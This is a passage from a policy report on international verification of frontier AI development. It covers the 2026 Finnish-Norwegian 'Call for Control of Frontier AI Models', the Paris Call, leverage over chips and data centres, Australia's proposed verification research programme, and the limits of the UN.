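Frontier developers would lose some secrecy about their plans. The governments could make declarations less revealing by using broad size bands and leaving out the purpose of each run. But if the bands were too broad, inspectors could not tell whether a run was just below a limit or far above it.

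#### Inspections

For this step, Harack and colleagues would rely on simple monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would go much further, restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training, while keeping access to current, safe AI applications. That would require China to drop its objection to slowing down, and the Trump administration to accept the kind of control it has promised to reject.

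The two countries might start with a smaller experiment, in which each opens one new civilian data centre to the other's inspectors and keeps all military work out of it. Inspectors could practise their procedures, and security agencies could learn what a visit revealed. But a successful visit would reveal nothing about the existing sites that worry the other side most, so critics in both countries could fairly ask when inspectors would see one of those.

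## What other governments and the United Nations can do

Other governments can set conditions for companies that operate on their territory, and train people and test equipment that the United States and China might both accept later. They cannot make either country open a data centre to inspectors. So far they have mostly issued declarations. The most ambitious is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026.

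### What the 22 leaders asked for

Støre acted after hearing warnings from inside AI companies. If the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products, he told a Norwegian news agency, the government would have stepped in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview). The leaders made three requests, which appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

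1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

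The leaders addressed that request to companies and did not promise to pass a law, which is the only way to make a test mandatory. They were even more cautious about verification. An institution that "enables" verification might send inspectors or only publish a manual for them. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he may want more than the text requires.

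The leaders also did not specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times points out. Someone would have to find out that a model had crossed a threshold before the institution could call a meeting, and if that person is the developer, the arrangement depends on self-reporting.

The 22 leaders came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) had signed at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that India, Japan and South Korea were also missing, but cautions that not signing does not necessarily mean opposing the call.

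Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

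The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) cites the September call and goes a little further. Its signers declared an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including verification, and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Yet only five of the 20 countries behind the September call had signed by the day after the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked force. It also sets no shared limits on risk that an evaluator could check.

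UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September Call on the day it appeared. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief the same day, and Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October.

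### What these governments control

Governments' most obvious source of influence is their control over access to customers. A government can forbid the sale of a model until an outside body has checked it, and the EU already has the power to demand access to models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check costs a developer $300 million a year in delays and lost secrets. A country where the developer earns $100 million a year cannot insist on the check alone, because the developer would rather leave. Five such countries can insist on it together, because leaving all of them would lose the developer $500 million a year.

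But a country that insists also risks losing access to the model. Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to frontier technology. It also finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU standards, has not yet appeared in AI.

A few places control parts of the chip supply chain that are very hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, could let ASML sell and service its machines only if the buyer recorded every AI chip it made. Inspectors would then know how many chips they had to account for.

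Using this influence would be difficult. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would probably have no seat in the proposed institution, and it relies heavily on the United States for its security. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition that Chatham House describes as explicitly based on supply-chain security and economic advantage. A government that joined for those benefits would hesitate to put pressure on American companies.

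Countries that host data centres have authority over the buildings, whoever owns the chips inside. They could make a planning permit or grid connection conditional on power meters, inspections or a customer register. A register would show who rents the chips, which location tracking cannot do. A host country also doesn't need the US Senate's approval to inspect a building in its territory. If only one country set such conditions, though, companies could build in a neighbouring country instead.

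Developers would benefit if several governments agreed to accept one trusted institute's results, because they could take one test instead of several. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting and plans to make AI a leading topic of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also mentioned her country's institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

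These institutes mostly need the developers' permission. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its institute in 2023. Chatham House says that is less than major laboratories spend in a week. The comparison reflects the companies' computing bills more than the price of a good test, but a small institute can't easily replace a developer's cooperation.

A country outside the race can also mediate. It could host talks, keep sealed records or supply inspectors whom neither power had chosen. Sweden played a similar role in the test ban by submitting the papers that led to the international group of seismologists.

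AI companies have shown some interest in an international body, though not always a neutral one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. At the G7 summit in Évian, Sam Altman called for a forum to set globally accepted testing standards, while Dario Amodei wanted a trade framework for chips that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Such a group could write useful tests, but China is unlikely to accept it as a mediator.

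### The Australian proposal

A week after the September Call, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed that Australia fund a research programme on AI verification. The think tank sees Australia's lack of a frontier developer as an advantage, because a country with its own laboratories might treat them leniently or use an inspection to copy a rival's methods. By that reasoning, Britain's institute, though better funded, is less neutral because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

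Australia already has much of what the programme would need, but in separate organisations. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has experience with nuclear and chemical verification but no responsibility for AI. The AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, works with frontier developers but has no explicit verification mandate. The two would plan the programme together and open it to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators.

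The researchers could begin by measuring data centres' electricity use, since early results suggest that patterns of power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Australia has 160 data centres in which to test this, with 90 more in development. The government could support voluntary pilots in which operators install measuring instruments and give researchers access. Designing the instruments into a new building is much cheaper than adding them later.

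The AI Safety Institute received A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. A verification programme with the same budget could employ about 30 people at an assumed A$250,000 each, if it spent nothing on equipment. Advanced AI servers are expensive, so its researchers would have to borrow most of their hardware. The costs in the table are rough judgements based on these figures.

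| Step | Likely cost to Australia | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research programme | About A$7.5 million a year at the institute's current scale | The cabinet, and Parliament through the budget |
| Power monitoring in existing data centres | Meters, staff and perhaps compensation for operators | Operators, and customers whose work the readings might reveal |
| New data centres with built-in instruments | Modest if planned early; borne partly by the builder | Investors, operators and planning authorities |
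| Australian inspectors in an international body | A share of the body's budget | The United States, China and the other members |

Only the last step needs the two leading powers. The first step could start with an Australian budget decision, although American cloud companies would have a say in any pilot at a site they own.

The institute concedes that China and the United States are unlikely to trust a US ally equally. China might regard an Australian inspector as effectively American. An inspection team that also included people from, say, Singapore and South Africa would be easier to accept.

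The proposal uses the nuclear test ban treaty as a precedent. In 1996 the talks were stuck because any single state could block the text, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. But the treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The precedent is also limited because a seismometer in the Northern Territory can detect an explosion in another country, while a power meter measures only the building it is attached to. Australia could help monitor foreign nuclear tests without asking permission, but it could practise AI verification only at home or where another government let it in.

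### Why the UN is unlikely to send inspectors soon

The UN already has the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House thinks both are useful for signalling a willingness to talk. But it finds that no international body, including the UN and the G20, has made substantial progress on governing AI or looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

One reason Chatham House gives is that the UN cannot generally override its members on technology and lacks the technical staff to keep up, a gap that spending cuts are widening. Another is that negotiating by consensus tends to reduce a text to whatever the least willing state will accept. Chatham House also judges that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights,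 the numbers that make up a trained model. It thinks durable rules may emerge only after a crisis.

The point about China is a strong objection to the most intrusive checks, but inspectors can count chips and read power meters without seeing any model weights. Australia's move in 1996 shows that supporters can bypass a blocked consensus, though they cannot bind a state that refuses to sign. The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and none of the five signed the September Call at its launch.

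A binding treaty may also require very little. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first legally binding treaty in the field, but the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that it could be seen as a set of minimum standards with few obligations.

### Dependence on American technology

In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). These controls were the background to the G7's discussion of AI in Évian, and they gave the leaders there a recent example of how the US government could cut off a model. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States might use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement.

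A government that depends on these models has to weigh any demand for inspections against the risk of losing access. According to a memo presented by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies have two bad choices, to accept this dependence or to use less AI and fall behind. The memo recommends a third option, that "bridge powers" pool their computing, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive frontier models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) adds that they could share the expensive first stage of training and sell to industries that need especially reliable AI.

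A joint model would give these countries more freedom to set conditions for American companies. But they would lose the advantage that the Lowy Institute sees in Australia, because once they had a frontier laboratory to protect, rivals would want to inspect them too and would have reason to suspect their inspectors of spying. A group of countries could divide the roles, with some building the model and others supplying the inspectors, but the builders and inspectors would need to be visibly separate.

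### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 states signed a declaration on AI's risks at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories included China and the United States, as Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reported. Britain and the United States announced testing institutes around the same time, and the summit produced an agreement to vet companies' models before release, according to Quartz.

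Six months later in Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on safety science. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the United States but not China. The group's institutes were to form a network and share information about models and incidents. Companies, including some from China, made voluntary safety commitments.

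The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on business. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," US Vice President J.D. Vance said there, in a speech quoted by TVC News. The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Both countries also removed "safety" from their institutes' names that year, as Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* notes. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, the White House presented a programme to export American AI that included financing for buyers.

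The institutes continued after the mood changed, and some now test models before companies release them. This is an achievement, but none of the summits gave a government the right to inspect another country's developers. Each host also chose its own theme, which made it easy for the next host to drop unfinished promises.

### Whether a coalition without the leading powers is worth having

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the September Call is a distraction. He argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says Europe and the United States could instead enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with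 prison.

The record of earlier appeals supports his impatience. In September 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. By early December, governments had issued more declarations but had not reached an agreement.

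However, enforcing domestic law cannot replace an international check, because it would not show the US government what is happening in a Chinese data centre. A government can also do both. The stronger objection is that the coalition's members control few of the models that anyone wants to inspect, and that the two leading powers may reject standards they did not help write.

Supporters can reply that the two powers may want those standards later. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks. If an accident made them want inspections, tested procedures and trained people from third countries could save years. The test ban gives this view some support, because its monitoring stations work even though the treaty is not in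 force.

But Soviet and American experts joined the seismologists' work early, long before their governments agreed to a full ban. The September coalition has no comparable group yet. It could invite American and Chinese engineers to help design and attack its equipment without asking either government to sign anything, although export controls would limit what they could share.

So far the symbolic view fits the evidence better, because the signers have made very few commitments that anyone could check. They could change this without waiting for the United States or China. For example, Canada, Norway and Singapore could each open one data centre to inspectors from the other two and publish the results.
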